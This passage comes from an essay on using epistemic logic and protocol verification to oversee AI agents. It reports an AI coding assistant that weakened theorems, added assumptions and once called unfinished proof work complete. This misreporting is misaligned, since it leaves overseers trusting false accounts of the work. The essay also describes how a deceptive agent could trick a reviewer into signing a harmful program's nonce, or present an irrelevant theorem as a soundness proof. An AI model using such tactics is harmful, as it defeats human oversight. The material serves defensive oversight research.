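To repair the protocol, Betty adds her name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Isabel, and when she sees Betty's name instead, she stops.

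### What this means for a deceptive agent

An AI agent with an account on the overseer's systems is in Isabel's position. Suppose a server issues a nonce for each program it is asked to run, and a human reviewer approves a program by signing its nonce. If the agent carries the messages between them, it can show the reviewer a harmless program with the nonce for a harmful one. The reviewer honestly approves the harmless program, and the agent brings the server a genuine signature for the harmful one. Requiring the reviewer to sign the program along with the nonce would prevent this.

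The honesty rule is a more direct problem. In the code example, suppose the overseer receives the message "sound", encrypted with a key that only it and the agent have. Encryption can show who sent a message, so by the source rule, the agent said that the code is sound. Encryption can't show whether the sender believes the message, but by the honesty rule, the agent does. The agent is an authority on its own code, so by the jurisdiction rule, the overseer can believe the message too. In df, the agent did send the message and does know whether the code is sound, so only the honesty step fails.

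### The Dolev-Yao adversary

Isabel did not break any encryption. She used only abilities that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave an attacker in a 1983 paper. This Dolev-Yao adversary, the usual attacker described earlier, controls the network, so it can read, block, redirect and forge messages, but it can decrypt a message only if it has the key. If it has a password encrypted with key k, and k encrypted with key j, it can recover k and then the password if and only if it also has j.

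Pucella distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Eavesdroppers only listen, active attackers control the network, and insiders control the network and are also registered users. The original Needham-Schroeder protocol is secure against an active attacker from outside but not against an insider. An overseer that models its agent as an outsider could therefore prove a protocol secure and still be open to an attack like Lowe's.

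### Making honesty an explicit premise

Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella (2017), in *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics*, translate BAN logic into ordinary operators for knowledge, time and probability. They let the modeller choose a set of "good" runs, typically those where nothing unlikely goes wrong, such as an attacker guessing a nonce. The main BAN terms then become:

| BAN term | Translation |
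|---|---|
| Alice believes F | Alice is certain that F is true if the run is good, and gives some probability to the run being good |
| Alice said m | Alice sent something that she knew contained m |
| Alice controls F | Alice believes F exactly when it is true |

Halpern and colleagues prove that the BAN rules are valid under this translation, and they state what each rule requires. Only the honesty rule requires an honest sender, which is one that says something only if it is certain the statement will still be true when the message arrives. A modeller can therefore drop the assumption that the agent is honest and keep the other rules. The overseer can still conclude that the agent said the code is sound, but not that the code is sound.

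The translation also fits the earlier idea of conditional assurance. If the good runs are those where the agent is honest (h), "the overseer believes s" means roughly K_O(h → s), provided the overseer gives honesty a nonzero probability. A reader of the proof can then see that it depends on h.

To handle encryption, Halpern and colleagues distinguish a string of symbols from the message it encodes. A party without the key knows which string it received but considers it possible that the string encodes something else, even where this is mathematically impossible. They can therefore use the ordinary definition of K without implying that every party can decrypt everything. The distinction also affects what a sender is responsible for. An agent that forwards an encrypted file it cannot read has not, under this definition, "said" what the file contains.

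### When knowledge operators are worth the cost

Pucella judges that epistemic logic has had several successes at defining security properties and somewhat fewer at verifying them. For example, it can define coercion resistance in elections. Whatever voting strategy a coercer demands, the voter must have another that achieves the voter's own aim, and the coercer must be unable to know which one the voter used. An overseer could require the same property when several reviewers vote on a release, so that an agent could not reliably bribe or threaten them.

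Verification tools often avoid K. To verify that a password stays secret, for instance, a tool can check that the attacker never reaches a state in which it could send the password. This is a safety property, so the tool can check it one run at a time. Pucella reports that such methods now check common confidentiality and authentication properties quite efficiently against Dolev-Yao adversaries.

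Wang asks whether adding K to a logic of time makes it more expressive. It does for at least one important kind of secrecy, the requirement that an observer never becomes sure whether p is true. If the parties share a clock, no formula of the modal mu-calculus, a very expressive logic of time, can state this requirement.

The extra expressive power can be expensive. The results that Wang collects for parties that share a clock and never forget anything include:

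| Formulas about time, plus | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about other parties' knowledge | Possible, but the time needed can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Common knowledge | No algorithm works in every case |
| One party's knowledge | As hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |

Most guarantees an overseer needs concern only its own knowledge, so they fall in the last row. Getting two overseers to act together would require one of the harder checks.

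### How large a protocol the tools can handle

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* gives recent running times for MCK. The protocols checked require several parties to all choose the same value in the same round, although some may fail. In the simplest protocol, FloodSet, each party repeatedly broadcasts every value it has seen. If up to t parties may fail, the parties in the standard version decide after t + 1 rounds.

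Checking with MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. With three parties, of which two may crash, those still running can decide after two rounds instead of three. By then, either a round has passed without a crash, so everyone still running has seen the same values, or a party has crashed in each round and only one is left. The researchers later proved a general rule for any number of parties.

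The table gives times for at most one faulty party and two possible values. The researchers stopped each computation after ten minutes.

| Parties | Check FloodSet | Check a version that counts messages | Work out when FloodSet can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 seconds | 0.29 seconds | 0.59 seconds |
| 4 | 0.67 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| 5 | 6.2 seconds | Over 10 minutes | 26 seconds |
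| 6 | 73 seconds | Over 10 minutes | Over 10 minutes |

With six parties and two possible faults, even the simplest check ran out of time. In earlier trials, many of the unfinished computations had run for up to two days. Much of the difficulty comes from the knowledge formulas. MCK took about two minutes to check a more complicated protocol with five parties against requirements without K, using a method that cannot handle knowledge formulas. When the requirements included those formulas, the check of the same protocol ran out of time with three parties.

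These protocols solve a problem called Byzantine agreement, but the faulty parties in the experiments could only crash or fail to send messages, not lie. A model that included lying would probably be larger, because a lying party can send many different messages, while a crashed party sends none.

### Repairing a proof with an AI assistant

A proof can cover protocols and programs of any size, but it may contain mistakes. A recent example comes from research on information flow, which studies whether a program's public outputs reveal its secret inputs. Pucella gives this example, in which h is secret and l is public:

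if h = 0 then h := h + 1 else l := l + 1

The program never copies h into l, but anyone who sees whether l has changed learns whether h was 0. The strictest policy, noninterference, requires public outputs to stay the same whatever the secret inputs are. Many useful programs violate this policy. A login screen, for example, reveals something about the password whenever it rejects a wrong guess.

Andrey Chudnov and David Naumann proposed a more flexible policy in 2018. One of their examples is a survey program that publishes either a person's real answer or a random one, depending on a coin flip. The public may learn the real answer only if the coin flip selects it. In general, an observer starts with a set of possible inputs and rules some out after each output. The program is secure if no output lets the observer rule out more than the policy allows. Chudnov and Naumann also gave a condition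 for security that is easier to check, but their proof that it was sufficient was flawed.

In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) repaired the proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. They wrote it for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The work took about three weeks, averaging an hour a day, and produced 10,577 lines of code. Naumann suspects a third of that would have been enough.

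The assistant found a counterexample to one of the paper's lemmas and then a flaw in Naumann's attempt to prove it. This led Naumann to change the definition of knowledge. But the assistant also made mistakes. When it got stuck on the main theorem, it proposed proving a less useful one. It sometimes made lemmas easier by adding assumptions, and it once described the work as substantively complete when part of it still depended on unproved axioms.

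Rocq checks that a theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but not that these are the ones its users intended. If an agent gives an overseer a machine-checked proof that its code is sound, the overseer does not have to trust the agent's reasoning, but it still has to check what the theorem says, how the proof defines "sound" and which axioms it uses. Otherwise a deceptive agent could present a true but irrelevant theorem as proof that its code is sound.

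### Finding a protocol

A model checker tests an existing protocol. An overseer might prefer to state a goal, such as K_O s, and have a computer find a series of messages and tests that achieves it. This is called epistemic planning. Its inputs are a starting epistemic model, a list of available event models and a goal formula.

Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can solve this problem in every case when there are several parties. Each product update can make the epistemic model larger, with no limit on its size. The worlds and links can therefore act as a computer's memory, and each event can carry out one step of a program. A planner that always gave the right answer could be used to determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

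A planner can always solve the problem if there is only one party, if the preconditions of events concern only basic facts and not what anyone knows, or if the overseer limits the length of the plan. With ten available events and at most six steps, there are about 1.1 million plans to check. If none works, the overseer knows that no plan of six or fewer steps works, but a longer one might. A two-run argument can sometimes rule out plans of every length.

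MCK can also complete a protocol, which is a more limited form of search. The modeller specifies who sends what and when, and MCK computes which observations give a party enough knowledge to act.

### Why these tools cannot check a large neural network directly

The method MCK used for the consensus protocols tends to work for up to about 100 or 200 yes-or-no variables. An AI system that reads text works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, representing one takes 17 variables, so 200 variables could hold only 11 tokens. MCK would also have to represent how the system chooses its next token, and that choice may depend on billions of weights.

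Even a much faster tool would need a definition of the property to check. To evaluate K_O h, it must be given the states in which the agent is honest, and nobody can yet determine these from a large network's weights.

An overseer can still check the protocol around the network. The modeller leaves out the agent's internal workings and lets the agent send, at any time, any message it could construct, as a Dolev-Yao insider can. The result then applies to every agent, whatever its weights, provided the description includes everything the agent can do. In the example of the server and the reviewer, this check would find the attack, because the agent can show the reviewer one program with the nonce for another.
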